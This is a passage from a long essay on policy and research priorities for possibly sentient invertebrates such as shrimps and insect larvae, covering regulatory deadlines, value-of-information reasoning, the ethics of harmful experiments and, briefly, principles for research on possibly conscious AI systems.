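There are encouraging signs for insects. The entomologist Meghan Barrett has founded an Insect Welfare Research Society to address some of the most serious gaps. Birch and Lars Chittka, who studies bees, have started a project on what crickets and black soldier fly larvae may need. Both began before Birch published his categories in 2024, so they show that researchers will respond to a gap in the evidence, but not that the label brings in funding. A welfare code is also affordable for a large industry.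 Birch expects commissioning one to cost tens of thousands, so it is hard to blame a long delay on cost alone.

### Deadlines, defaults and limits on growth

The simplest remedy would be a deadline for deciding what to do about each investigation priority. Officials could be required to decide by a fixed date, on whatever evidence existed, whether the animal had become a candidate and which precautions were already worth taking. The deadline should not require scientists to determine whether the animal is sentient, which they may never manage. American experience with endangered species suggests that the responsible agency will miss such deadlines unless it has enough staff and money. As with chemicals, outsiders would also need the right to go to court when it missed one.

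A stronger remedy would be to promote the animal to sentience candidate automatically if nobody had done an adequate study by the deadline. A company would then have a reason to fund research, because leaving the question open would no longer protect it from regulation. But Birch defines a sentience candidate by the evidence, and a missed deadline is not evidence that a shrimp can suffer. Governments could instead leave the animal's classification alone but, after the deadline, be required to consider precautions for it as they would for a candidate. That would be enough to deal with eyestalk removal. Experts could recommend ending the practice, as Birch imagines, by pointing to farms that seem to be financially viable without it, and a breeder could no longer reply that the law requires nothing until someone has proved suffering.

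An automatic rule could also encourage worthless studies. A company might test a few larvae badly and claim to have met its obligation. An independent body would therefore have to approve the study design, much as the FDA judges whether studies of an interim additive are adequate. Governments would need to stagger the deadlines, because imposing them on thousands of species at once would produce rushed decisions or another backlog.

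The remaining option is to limit expansion while research continues. This doesn't require knowing which slaughter method is kindest, and it keeps the number of animals at risk from growing. It would suit insect farming, where a government could cap output or allow only small farms until independent studies were complete. But a cap might increase suffering elsewhere. Insects can replace fishmeal in animal feed, so restricting insect farming could lead people to catch more fish, which are already sentience candidates. Production might also move to countries with weaker rules.

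A cap would help shrimps much less, because it would leave hundreds of billions of them on farms under existing conditions. A fixed date for considering precautions, whether or not new studies have been done, seems more useful for them. Insect farming is still small enough in many countries for a temporary limit to be practical, but the limit would also need an end date. Otherwise, insect farmers could wait as long as soft drink makers did.

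## Choosing which uncertain cases to study first

Deadlines for deciding about investigation priorities won't achieve much unless somebody has already paid for the right studies, and there is little money for them. The Arthropoda Foundation, a charity that funds research on the welfare of insects and shrimps, gave out about $160,000 in 2025. Fischer (2025), in *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs*, reports that this paid for seven studies and that the foundation could easily have funded more. Fischer is the foundation's president and was appealing for donations, but the sums are small regardless.

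Decision theorists would prioritize studies by their value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the study is done before the decision is made. By this measure, a study that couldn't change anyone's decision has no value, even if its results would be interesting or it concerns the animals we are most unsure about.

### How much a study is worth

Suppose a government is considering a precaution for a farmed animal. Let p be the chance that the animal is sentient, H the harm the precaution would prevent if the animal is sentient, and C the cost of the precaution, measured in the same units as H. On average the precaution prevents p × H of harm, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/H. With invented values of 100 for H and 10 for C, the government should act when p is above 0.1.

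Now imagine a perfect study that reveals whether the animal is sentient. The government would then pay for the precaution only if it was needed, and could expect to gain p(H − C). Without the study, the best it can do is pH − C if it acts and 0 if it doesn't, whichever is larger. The difference is what the study is worth:

Value of perfect information = min(pH, C) − pC

At p = 0.05, the government would do nothing without the study. The study has a one in twenty chance of revealing that the government should act, which would bring a net gain of 90, so the study is worth 4.5. At p = 0.3, the government would act anyway, but the study has a 70 per cent chance of saving it an unnecessary cost of 10, so the study is worth 7. At p = 0.1, acting and not acting look equally good, and the study is worth 9, the most it can be worth with this H and C.

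Real studies sometimes give wrong results. Suppose a study gives a positive result for 80 per cent of sentient animals and 20 per cent of non-sentient ones. At p = 0.05, the chance of a correct positive is 0.04 and the chance of a false positive is 0.19. About one positive in six would be correct, which is above the threshold of one in ten, so the government should act on a positive result. Doing so would prevent an average of 0.04 × 100 = 4 units of harm at an average cost of 0.23 × 10 = 2.3, so the study is worth 1.7.

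| Chance of sentience (p) | Best choice without a study | Value of a perfect study | Value of the imperfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Do nothing | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Do nothing | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | Either | 9 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | Act | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Act | 5 | 0 |

The imperfect study has no value at p = 0.5, where uncertainty about sentience is greatest, because the government would act whatever the result. Even a negative result would leave a 20 per cent chance that the animal is sentient. At p = 0.02, a positive result would raise the chance only to about 8 per cent, and the government would still do nothing. The study is most valuable when p is near the threshold for acting.

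If a precaution costs a fixed amount per animal, doubling the number of animals doubles both H and C. This leaves the threshold unchanged but doubles the value of the study.

These formulas leave out time. A government that already has reason to act at p = 0.3 shouldn't wait for the study, because any suffering would continue in the meantime. It can take the precaution now and drop it later if the results justify that.

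### Whose decision would change

The same study can be useful to one organisation and useless to another. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the current state of evidence for farmed insect sentience* (2023) holds that farmed insects should be assumed sentient until evidence confirms otherwise. An organisation that already assumes this would change its mind only after a convincing negative result, whereas a government that does nothing for insects would change its policy only after a positive one.

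Convincing negative results are hard to get. If a shrimp fails to learn something, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong task. Reho, a pain researcher who wrote a 2026 guide to studying shrimp sentience, thinks it could take much longer to show that a species fails a criterion than to show that it meets one. New research on sentience is therefore likely to be more useful to people who are not yet taking precautions than to those who are.

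Some people would act on such a low probability of sentience that hardly any study could change what they do. Before writing his guide, Reho ran an online poll asking how convinced people were that whiteleg shrimps are sentient. One person replied that the scale should be logarithmic, because helping shrimps might be highly cost-effective even if they had only a 1 per cent chance of being sentient. Someone who believes this has no practical reason to pay for a study that might move the probability from 10 per cent to 40. But most respondents were either very sceptical or fairly confident, and they tended to say that new evidence could easily change their minds. Research could therefore matter a good deal to the sceptics.

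An estimate of sentience can also affect how people divide money between causes. Animal Charity Evaluators calculates that if its figure for the sentience of bugs were as low as one in a billion, farmed land animals would matter 2.4 to 24 times as much as all bugs combined. It concludes that more precise estimates could be quite useful. This is an informal version of the same reasoning, although no experiment is likely to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

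### Published rankings

Rethink Priorities produced one of the earlier research agendas, *Next Steps in Invertebrate Welfare, Part 1*, after surveying the evidence on 53 possible indicators of consciousness in 12 groups of invertebrates. The survey found no evidence either way for 43.6 per cent of the combinations of indicator and group. Daniela Waldhorn, who wrote the agenda, gave priority to features that experts seem to agree are necessary for consciousness, beginning with nociceptors and their connections to central parts of the nervous system. She also wanted more work on painkillers, long-term learning and motivational trade-offs, the last of which was the most neglected indicator. She wanted to add groups to the survey, including snails, bivalves, penaeid shrimps and insects that people eat.

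The agenda doesn't rank these groups or estimate what a study of each would cost. In his guide, Reho takes the eight criteria that Birch's team used and considers which ones researchers should test first in penaeid shrimps. For each criterion, he judged how likely it already seems that shrimps meet it and how much a positive result should count as evidence of sentience. He also considered cost, the time needed, how the criteria depend on one another, and how invasive the experiments would be.

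| Criterion | Confidence that shrimps meet it, before new studies | Weight of a positive result | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | High | Low | Low |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | High | Low | Low |
| 3. Connections between the two | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Drugs change responses to harm | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Low | High | High |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Low | Medium | High |
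| 7. Associative learning | Medium | High | High |
| 8. Valuing painkillers when injured | Low | High | Medium |

Waldhorn puts nociceptors near the top of her agenda, while Reho puts them at the bottom of his. Both agree that an animal probably needs something like nociceptors to feel pain, but Reho's order makes more sense for shrimps. If nearly everyone expects shrimps to have nociceptors, finding them would change few minds. Finding none would be more surprising, but researchers would first suspect a problem with the method.

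Reho gives the eighth criterion only medium priority, although he thinks meeting it would be almost convincing by itself. To test whether an injured shrimp prefers a place where it received a painkiller, researchers must first be able to teach a shrimp to associate places with events, and nobody has yet developed a way to do that with these species. Experiments on the seventh criterion, learning, would supply the method, which is partly why he ranks it higher.

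A regulator should probably rank the eighth criterion higher than Reho does. Reho wants to change how confident people are that shrimps are sentient, but a regulator also needs to know what to do for them. An experiment showing that a drug relieves an injured shrimp would help with both. The sensible plan would be to fund the learning experiments now and commit money for the painkiller experiments if the learning experiments succeed.

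As a rule of thumb, Reho estimates that studying one criterion in one species costs $100,000, roughly enough to pay one researcher for a year. Fischer uses the same figure. Reho admits that it may be optimistic where researchers have to develop new methods, but he thinks they could study a few more criteria in shrimps for less than $1 million. Campaigners already spend millions of dollars a year on improving shrimp welfare, so it would be worth spending a fraction of that to find out whether the money is well directed. Reho still accepts that practical measures for shrimps deserve more effort than research into their sentience.

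### Shrimps, larvae, snails and spiders

Reho's guide covers only shrimps. Nobody seems to have published a formal calculation comparing research on shrimps with research on the other investigation priorities, but a rough comparison is still possible.

| Animals | Numbers affected | Main gap | Ease of study | What a positive result might change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penaeid shrimps | Hundreds of billions farmed | Nearly all behavioural tests | Moderate: methods used on crabs need adapting | Eyestalk removal, crowding and slaughter |
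| Farmed insect larvae | Mealworms alone number about 300 billion a year | Whether they learn from being hurt | Moderate: good tools exist for fruit flies but not for farmed species | Licences and limits on a young industry |
| Snails and slugs | Fewer on farms, though interest is growing | More demanding kinds of learning | Fairly easy: some species are standard laboratory animals | Rules for snail farms |
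| Spiders | Mostly pets, as far as precautions are concerned | Tests for markers of pain | Fairly easy for jumping spiders, unknown for tarantulas | Rules on keeping tarantulas |

Spiders would come last in this comparison, although Birch thinks the evidence on them is stronger than the evidence on snails. A few good experiments might make spiders sentience candidates, but the resulting precautions would protect relatively few animals. People kill a great many spiders in houses and fields, but it is hard to think of a proportionate precaution they would take in response to a positive result.

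Snails are a better choice for early study than one would expect from their small numbers on farms. Researchers have studied learning in sea slugs and pond snails for decades, and new studies could build on that work. Acting on the results would also be easier while snail farming is still small.

The choice between shrimps and larvae is closer. A single species, the whiteleg shrimp, makes up a large share of farmed shrimps, so one set of experiments could apply to a vast number of animals. Results on larvae are harder to generalise, because the farmed species differ and a larva's brain changes as it grows. But there is even less evidence on larvae. Animal Charity Evaluators could find no research on the cognitive abilities, sentience or suffering of mealworms. The closest it found was some evidence that the adult beetles can distinguish numbers.

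A large gap in knowledge does not justify a study unless the study would also provide the right kind of evidence. Rethink Priorities describes research that counted the brain cells of black soldier flies at different stages of development, the first such study in any insect. It notes that nobody had previously described the nervous system of this popular farmed invertebrate, and suggests that the counts may help in assessing whether the flies are sentient. A first-stage larva has about 2,300 brain cells and a last-stage larva about 20,000. Birch, however, considers neuron counts very weak evidence, so on his approach these figures would barely affect a regulator's decision. A test of whether last-stage larvae avoid places where they were hurt would be much more informative.

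Shrimps should probably come first, because results on one species would apply widely. Larvae should probably be a close second. The order could change if, for example, a country were about to license its first large insect farms. A study of larvae would then be much more valuable there, because the decision would be harder to reverse once the farms were built.

### Is it sentient, or what would harm it?

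Research on sentience affects p, and research on what harms an animal affects H because a precaution prevents suffering only if it works. Suppose a shrimp has a 0.3 chance of being sentient and a proposed stunner has a 0.5 chance of working. The other numbers are as before, so the stunner prevents 100 units of harm if it works and the shrimp is sentient, and none otherwise. Using it now is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 5.

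If researchers could establish for certain whether the stunner works, the government would buy it only if it did. The expected gain would rise to 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10, so the study would be worth 5, compared with 3.2 for the imperfect study of sentience. If the chance of sentience were only 0.05, neither study would be worth anything. The government would not buy even a stunner that worked, and a positive result from the imperfect study of sentience would not justify buying one that might fail. A perfect study of sentience would still be worth 2.

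This suggests studying sentience first in animals for which nobody is yet willing to take precautions, and studying harm first in animals such as crabs, for which people already accept that some precautions are due. Shrimps need both kinds of research, since some retailers already require stunning while many farms take no precautions. Reho cites a £118,000 project at the University of Stirling that recorded electrical activity in the brains of whiteleg shrimps. A preprint from the project suggests that giving shrimps an electric shock before putting them in ice reduces signs of consciousness. The project did not directly test whether shrimps are sentient, but it helps people who have already decided to stun them choose a method.

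The two purposes can also lead researchers to rank the same experiment differently. Finding nociceptors in shrimps would add little to the case for sentience. But if a slaughter method takes several minutes, studying whether a shrimp's nociceptors keep signalling throughout or stop after a few seconds could help people choose between methods.

Researchers have also tried to rank the harms. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* estimates how many hours of pain 18 threats cause farmed shrimps, converting pains of different intensities into a single measure. It estimates that the average shrimp spends the equivalent of 157 hours in "disabling" pain, with a 90 per cent interval from 28 to 356 hours. The worst threats are chronic conditions that affect most of the animals, and high stocking density is among the top three. Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for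 helping farmed shrimp* reports that about half of farmed shrimps die before they reach slaughter age.

These estimates rely heavily on judgement and are meaningless if shrimps can't feel pain. They still give a reason to study crowding as well as slaughter, because better stunning doesn't help shrimps that die in the pond.

### If no study can settle the question

The value of perfect information is useful even though no experiment can conclusively establish that a shrimp is sentient, because it sets an upper limit on what any study is worth. If a study costs more than that limit, nobody needs to estimate its accuracy to reject it. The imperfect study in the example did not settle the question, but it was still worth 1.7 because it changed what the government should do.

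A more serious problem is that nobody knows how accurate these studies are, since researchers can't check them on animals they know to be non-sentient. If 40 per cent of non-sentient animals passed, instead of 20 per cent, the study at p = 0.05 would have no value. Critics who think simple mechanisms can produce trade-offs and learning might well consider 40 per cent too low.

This is a reason to spend some of the money on better methods, not only on more species. Browning and Birch say a key priority is to find better ways to distinguish conscious from unconscious feelings, probably by adapting methods from research on people. If such work raised the rate of correct positives to 90 per cent and cut false positives to 10 per cent, the value of the study at p = 0.05 would rise from 1.7 to 3.1. The improvement would also apply to other animals that researchers could test in the same way.

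### If nobody can supply the numbers

H and C also need a common unit, and there is no agreed way to weigh a shrimp's suffering against a farmer's money. Even p is controversial among people who work on these questions. *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience*, by Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues, describes how the four members of Rethink Priorities' invertebrate team split evenly over whether to publish numerical estimates. They eventually published an unofficial piece in which each member could choose whether to give figures, and two of them gave figures.

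The same disagreement affects what gets funded. In the discussion below Fischer's appeal, the donor Vasco Grilo argued for more research on soil animals. He estimated that for every black soldier fly larva or mealworm on a farm, there are 83 million springtails and 12.8 billion nematodes in soil. With so many animals, even a small chance that they are sentient could make their welfare outweigh everything the foundation does for farmed animals.

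Fischer replied that the evidence on most arthropods is too thin for anyone to give meaningful probabilities, and that such calculations are "guesses stacked on guesses". He prefers to fund research on animals for which precautionary reasoning can lead to action. Mal Graham, who helps choose the foundation's grants, added that nobody understands well enough what would help soil animals. Grilo answered that a lack of evidence is a reason to do research, and that evidence was once lacking for black soldier fly larvae too.

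Fischer and Graham have the better case for now. If nobody knows of a precaution that would help a nematode in a field, learning that it is sentient would have little practical value until someone found one. But Grilo is right that a funder who always waits for good evidence before paying for research will never get that evidence for neglected animals. Graham said the foundation would pay for a round of studies on soil invertebrates if interested donors gave enough money. That seems a reasonable compromise, since most of the foundation's present funds are informally reserved for farmed insects and shrimps.

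A funder who rejects numerical probabilities can still favour studies that could change a decision. Before approving a study, she can ask the applicants which decision it might change, who would make that decision, and what result would persuade that person. If a shrimp breeder, a regulator and a campaigner would all carry on as before whatever the result, she should fund something else. Citizens' panels could help by saying in advance what evidence would lead them to recommend a given precaution.

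### Easy animals and neglected ones

Without outside direction, researchers tend to study animals that are easy to keep and for which good tools already exist. Fruit flies are the clearest example. Fischer describes how one team gave them the human receptor for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. When the team added capsaicin to their food, the flies starved instead of eating it. Another team used light to activate the flies' nociceptors. Decades of work on fruit fly genetics made these experiments possible, and they would be hard to repeat on mealworms.

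Reho notes that the scientific literature on shrimps also covers carideans, which people often keep in aquariums, more often than the penaeids that fill most shrimp farms. Funding has been similarly lopsided. Rethink Priorities calculated that invertebrates make up more than 99.9 per cent of animals but received less than 1 per cent of spending by the effective animal activism movement.

Value-of-information reasoning can make this bias worse. A study of a familiar animal is cheaper and more likely to succeed, so it looks like the better choice, and each success makes the next study of that animal easier. The calculation should therefore include the later research that a study makes possible. The first learning experiment on whiteleg shrimps may produce a weak result, but it would give other laboratories a method they could use.

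Studying an animal that is easy to study first is sometimes right, if the result tells us something about a neglected one. Experiments on fruit fly larvae could show which parts of a larval brain matter for avoiding harm, and researchers could then look for the same parts in mealworms. Funders who pay for the fruit fly experiments should ask for the mealworm work too. They could also reserve part of each year's budget for animals that people farm in large numbers and nobody has tested. They would judge those proposals only against one another, so that a mealworm proposal doesn't compete with one from a better-equipped fruit fly laboratory.

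## Testing for suffering while limiting harm

Researchers may have to hurt an animal to find out whether it qualifies as a sentience candidate. To test whether an injured shrimp seeks out a painkiller, for example, they have to find an injured shrimp or injure one themselves. If shrimps can suffer, the experiment causes the suffering it is meant to detect, but it does them no harm if they feel nothing.

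The animals usually have no legal protection either. In 2006 and 2007, researchers put caustic soda on the eyestalks of glass prawns, some of which they had first treated with benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. According to *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming*, each group had 18 prawns, and the researchers expected only one group to have an unpleasant experience. The results suggested that three groups had one, apparently because the anaesthetic was unpleasant too. No law restricted the experiment at the time, and British law still wouldn't restrict it.

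### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Most rules on animal experiments follow the 3Rs, three principles that William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959. Replacement means using something other than an animal where possible. Reduction means using no more animals than the scientific question requires, and refinement means making the experiment less harmful to the animals that are still used.

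The replacement for an animal is sometimes another animal. *The 3Rs*, from the UK's national centre for these principles (NC3Rs), counts fruit flies and nematodes as "partial replacement" because scientists do not currently consider them capable of suffering. The Canadian Council on Animal Care is more cautious. Its *Three Rs* defines "relative replacement" as switching to animals with a significantly lower potential for pain, such as some invertebrates. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* compares four definitions of replacement. Two would accept live animals that feel nothing, but only one would accept animals that are merely less sentient.

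Lewbart and Zachariah report that efforts to spare vertebrates have increased the use of invertebrates in research, largely because people believe that invertebrates don't feel pain. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, so on his view a laboratory that switches from mice to adult flies replaces one candidate with another, and it may use far more animals. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) advises against blanket recommendations to replace vertebrates with insects. The switch may still be right in a particular case, but researchers should have to justify it by comparing the evidence of sentience, the numbers of animals and what would happen to them.

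NC3Rs also counts computer models as full replacement. This is reasonable for nearly all of today's models, but a faithful emulation of a mouse's brain would itself be a sentience candidate in Birch's scheme.

### Milder tests

Replacement is of little use in research on sentience itself, because studying something other than shrimps won't usually tell us whether shrimps feel pain. So researchers have to rely mainly on reduction and refinement.

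One refinement is to keep the stimulus too weak to damage tissue and let the animal escape it. Elwood describes an experiment in which he and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs shocks that started at a low voltage and slowly increased. A crab could end the shocks by leaving its shell. The voltage at which the crabs first flinched was the same in good and poor shells, but crabs in poor shells left at a lower voltage. The crabs therefore seemed to flinch by reflex but to take the quality of the shell into account when deciding whether to leave.

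Stuart Barr and Elwood put shore crabs, which normally avoid light, in a lit arena with a dark shelter. Crabs that entered the shelter received 0, 6 or 12 volts. After fifteen trials, they were more likely to enter if the arena was bright and the shocks were weak. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* used only ten crabs in each of six groups, two of which received no shocks. The crabs could avoid shocks by staying out of the shelter, and bumblebees in another experiment could avoid heat by choosing unheated feeders.

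These designs can show motivational trade-offs and learning, but not whether an animal tends a wound or values a painkiller, because the animal has no wound to tend or pain to relieve. Being free to leave may also protect animals less than it seems to. Some of the hermit crabs that abandoned their shells stayed out for the full 15 minutes of observation, although they need shells to survive.

Researchers can also test pain relief during an injury that would happen anyway. Prawn farmers remove eyestalks from breeding females, and Passantino and colleagues cite a study in which lignocaine, a local anaesthetic, reduced one species' aversive responses to the procedure. Such an experiment may leave the animals better off than they would have been without it. It shows whether a drug changes the response to harm, and if the prawns could later choose between places where they had or hadn't received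 the drug, it could also show whether they valued it. It provides little evidence about trade-offs. Researchers also need a group that gets the drug without the injury, since the drug itself can leave animals limp, as morphine did with crabs, or irritate them, as benzocaine seems to have done with the glass prawns.

Rewards avoid most of these problems. To test for judgement biases, researchers can give bees unexpected sugar instead of shaking them, as Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka did in 2016. In 2022 Chittka's group reported that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without getting any food. This may be a form of play, but it might also be an instinct left over from handling flowers, with no pleasure involved. Such findings may be evidence of pleasure, but they can't show wound tending or pain relief, and they give a regulator little idea of what harms a bee.

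Field workers and vets can observe animals that are already hurt. In some fisheries, people twist the claws off crabs and throw the crabs back alive. Experimenters removed a claw this way from brown crabs and found that the crabs held their remaining claw over the wound when another crab confronted them. An observer could look for the same behaviour in crabs that a fishery has already declawed, without injuring more animals. Veterinary reports of tarantulas rubbing an injured limb are similar evidence.

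Observation can reveal wound tending and welfare risks, but it provides weak evidence about trade-offs, learning and the effects of drugs because nobody controls the conditions. Observers may also fail to measure what matters. Crump and colleagues point out that the entomologists who described insects putting full weight on a crushed foot never measured the force. They add that soldiers sometimes keep fighting with life-threatening injuries, so behaving normally after an injury doesn't prove that an animal can't feel pain.

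Anatomists can do some of their work on existing specimens. Staining preserved brains, as Nicholas Strausfeld's team did with crustaceans, can reveal regions that combine information and sometimes the pathways leading to them. Tests for nociceptors usually need living tissue, but not always a whole animal. Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes recorded from the nerves of antennules detached from crayfish and found clear responses to heat, but no consistent response to acid or alkali. They also brought a hot soldering iron close to live crayfish, and the crayfish tried to hold it away.

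Another option is to record from an animal under anaesthetic and kill it before it wakes. Russell and Burch counted this as partial replacement, according to Norecopa's *The Three Rs*. The method requires an anaesthetic that works on the species, and for many invertebrates nobody is sure which ones do. None of this anatomical work can show how the animal behaves when hurt.

Researchers can sometimes stop early, whichever test they use. Suppose they want to know whether injured shrimps prefer a chamber where they received a painkiller, and a shrimp with no preference would choose it half the time. They could test 20 shrimps and call the result positive if 15 or more chose the chamber. Or they could pause after 10 shrimps, stop with a positive result if at least 9 had chosen it, give up if 5 or fewer had, and otherwise test all 20 and judge the result by the same rule. The chance of a false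 positive would still be under 3 per cent. If injured shrimps chose the chamber nine times out of ten, the researchers would need about 13 animals on average and would detect the preference about 99 per cent of the time.

In 2017, Konrad Neumann and colleagues simulated designs like this for laboratory research. With a large effect and 18 animals per group, the designs used about 80 per cent of the planned animals on average. Researchers must fix the stopping rule in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping whenever the result looks good produces more false positives. They can combine early stopping with a test for any marker, but it doesn't make the test less painful for the animals tested.

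Researchers can't gather some evidence without causing harm. For example, tobacco hornworm larvae seem to tend the exact site of an injury. Such evidence about larvae is rare, and a laboratory can't reliably repeat the experiment without injuring some of them.

### How severe were the well-known experiments?

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) requires countries to classify procedures on protected animals as mild, moderate or severe, unless the animal is under anaesthetic throughout and never wakes. Its annex, *Severity Classification of Procedures*, treats a brief, mildly painful stimulus as mild if the animal can successfully avoid it. If the animal can't escape and is likely to be moderately distressed, the procedure is moderate. Inescapable electric shock, which experimenters use to produce learned helplessness, for example, is severe.

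The directive doesn't cover insects or decapods, so the ranking below is only a rough estimate of where some experiments would fall if the animals can suffer. It includes a fish experiment that *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (Elwood, 2021) describes as a model for later work on decapods.

| Experiment | What the animals went through | Approximate severity |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebees given an unexpected reward | Sugar, and a simulated predator attack in part of the study | None to mild |
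| Bumblebees offered heated feeders | Heat that they could avoid | Mild |
| Shore crabs choosing between light and shock | Up to 12 volts in a shelter that they could avoid | Mild to moderate |
| Glass prawns brushed with acid or caustic soda | An irritant on one antenna, with prolonged rubbing | Moderate |
| Trout injected with acid in the lips | Prolonged rocking and rubbing | Moderate |
| Octopuses injected with acid in an arm | Prolonged irritation, which a painkiller relieved in some | Moderate |
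| Shore crabs injected with formalin in a claw | Rubbing and reduced use of the claw, which a fifth of them cast off | Moderate to severe |
| Crayfish exposed to electric fields | A shock every 5 seconds for 30 minutes | Severe |
| Brown crabs with a claw twisted off | An open wound and the loss of a limb | Severe |

The more severe experiments didn't always produce better evidence. The crayfish received about 360 shocks. They flipped their tails vigorously, and their body chemistry changed. Shocks too weak to cause flipping produced no such change, so the exertion might have caused it.

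Elwood and a colleague later gave shore crabs a shock every 10 seconds for only two minutes. Many of these crabs walked about, so the researchers could compare them with unshocked crabs that also walked. The shocked crabs had more lactate, a sign of stress, and exertion was a much less likely explanation than in the earlier, harsher experiment. The crayfish study is still valuable for its separate result with the anxiety drug.

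### When a harmful test is justified

Suppose a study would injure 100 shrimps and has a 1 per cent chance of leading farmers to spare a million shrimps a similar injury. On average it would spare 10,000 shrimps, a hundred times as many as it injured. The probability that shrimps are sentient doesn't affect this ratio, because if they feel nothing, the study neither harms nor helps them. So a researcher can't excuse a pointless experiment by saying that shrimps are probably not sentient, since that would make the benefits just as doubtful as the harm.

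However, with hundreds of billions of shrimps on farms, this arithmetic could justify almost any experiment. There should also be a fixed limit, and the one in the EU directive for protected animals is suitable. It forbids procedures likely to cause severe, long-lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, with exceptions under a safeguard clause. Researchers could apply the same limit to investigation priorities without waiting for the law to change.

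The chance that a harmful experiment will persuade anyone is the easiest estimate to exaggerate. Critics who want unequivocal proof of sentience won't change their minds after one more experiment with acid. A harmful study, like any other, should be able to change a decision, but the researchers should also have to explain why a milder test wouldn't be enough.

The test also has to be good enough to answer the question. In the study of injured honeybees and morphine, the bees had no opioid receptors to detect the drug. The experimenters also offered the morphine and the ordinary food at the same time, so even an animal that could benefit from morphine might not have learned which feeder brought relief. So the experimenters injured those bees and learned very little. Using too few animals can be just as wasteful, so reduction sometimes means using more animals in one experiment to avoid repeating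 it.

No one can use a result to protect animals until they know about it. Barr and Elwood did their experiment on light and shock in 2008 but didn't publish it until 2024, two years after Parliament recognised crabs as sentient.

### Review where the law requires none

Some universities already review the ethics of research on insects. Jess Stokes, Bob Fischer and Meghan Barrett surveyed British institutions and entomologists, and the Royal Entomological Society summarised their results in July 2026. Of the institutions that responded, 51.6 per cent required some form of ethics review for research on insects. The true share may be lower, since institutions interested in insect welfare were probably more likely to respond. The earliest reported requirement dated from 2008. Among the researchers, 44.6 per cent thought review improved the quality of research and 39.6 per cent thought it made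 no difference. Some worried about paperwork and restrictions.

Reviewers can also use the Insect Welfare Research Society's *Guidelines for Protecting and Promoting Insect Welfare in Research* (2023), which apply the 3Rs to insects. In the January 2024 version, the society advises researchers to calculate beforehand how many insects they need and to prefer non-invasive methods, such as measuring temperature with a thermal camera instead of a probe. If an experiment causes serious stress, they should decide in advance how early they can end it by killing the insects. The society wants death to take less than a second or to happen under anaesthetic. It has also produced *Guidelines for Protecting and Promoting Decapod Crustacean Welfare*, adapted from its advice on insects.

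The society recommends anaesthetising insects with cold, carbon dioxide or isoflurane, but acknowledges significant uncertainty about which methods work best. Cold leaves lobsters responsive, so it might also immobilise some insects without making them insensible. The society therefore tells researchers to allow extra time, but this won't help if the method never makes the insect insensible. Anaesthetics also can't protect animals in experiments that measure their responses to pain.

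Research on investigation priorities should get a level of review that depends on what the researchers plan to do. Observation and reward studies might need only a short form. For procedures that would count as moderate in severity for a vertebrate, a committee should ask about milder alternatives, the number of animals, the stopping rule and publication plans. Severe procedures should also need approval from someone outside the institution. The Royal Entomological Society's *Insect Welfare and Best Practices Hub* already offers much of the paperwork, including a template ethics form and a sheet for scoring insects' distress, as well as help with planning endpoints.

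A scientist would then need permission to shock twenty larvae, while a farm next door could kill millions without it. This would be an unfair burden if it discouraged the research most likely to help larvae. A committee can reduce the burden by deciding within a few weeks. It should also review every harmful experiment on these animals, whatever the subject, so that toxicologists face at least as much scrutiny as scientists studying pain.

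### Experiments on AI systems

An AI researcher who builds a system to test might create a being that can suffer, whereas animal researchers study creatures that already exist. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) propose five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily. They recommend that any organisation doing the most advanced AI research adopt them, even if it has no interest in consciousness, because it could build a conscious system by accident.

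The first principle is that research should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems and to understand the benefits and risks of consciousness in AI. Under the second, organisations should try to build conscious systems only if doing so would contribute significantly to those aims and they have effective ways to minimise suffering. If an organisation believes it has built a conscious system by accident, it should generally pause the work and not release the system.

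The 3Rs apply fairly well to AI systems. Researchers could use a simpler system instead of a more complex one, run fewer copies for less time, and change procedures that might be unpleasant. In the points game, researchers made a refinement of this sort by describing pain to language models instead of trying to cause it. Butlin and Lappas also want researchers to ask whether an AI system's rights would be more like a person's or an animal's, and whether it could consent. A language model's agreement would be weak evidence of consent because developers train models to be helpful, whereas a crab shows more clearly what it wants when it leaves a shelter.

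The third principle is to proceed in phases. Organisations should understand the systems they have before building ones more likely to be conscious, assess systems repeatedly during development, and consult outside experts about whether to continue. Sequential experiments limit harm in a similar way, because researchers check early results before exposing more animals.

Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium, which would go further. Butlin and Lappas reply that developers might still create conscious systems while pursuing greater capabilities, and would then know less about how to recognise or protect them. This is a good argument for developing tests and studying existing systems, but a weaker one for deliberately building a system that is likely to be conscious, which Butlin and Lappas accept needs much stronger justification. Their principles leave each organisation to judge whether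 its own project meets that standard. They want independent experts to audit its assessments of consciousness, but nobody outside the organisation could stop the project.

Butlin and Lappas's fourth principle, on sharing knowledge, differs from good practice in animal research. A scientist who finds that shrimps value painkillers should publish everything, so that others can repeat the work and farmers can act on it. Under the principle, a team that believed it had built a conscious AI system should share what it had learned but generally keep the full technical details from the public, because others could use them to make and mistreat copies. Withholding the details would make the team's claim harder for outsiders to check, so Butlin and Lappas would let vetted experts and authorities see them.

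The fifth principle is to avoid overconfident claims in public. A company shouldn't promise to "solve consciousness", because that could start a race to build conscious machines. It also shouldn't train its chatbot to insist that no AI could ever be conscious.
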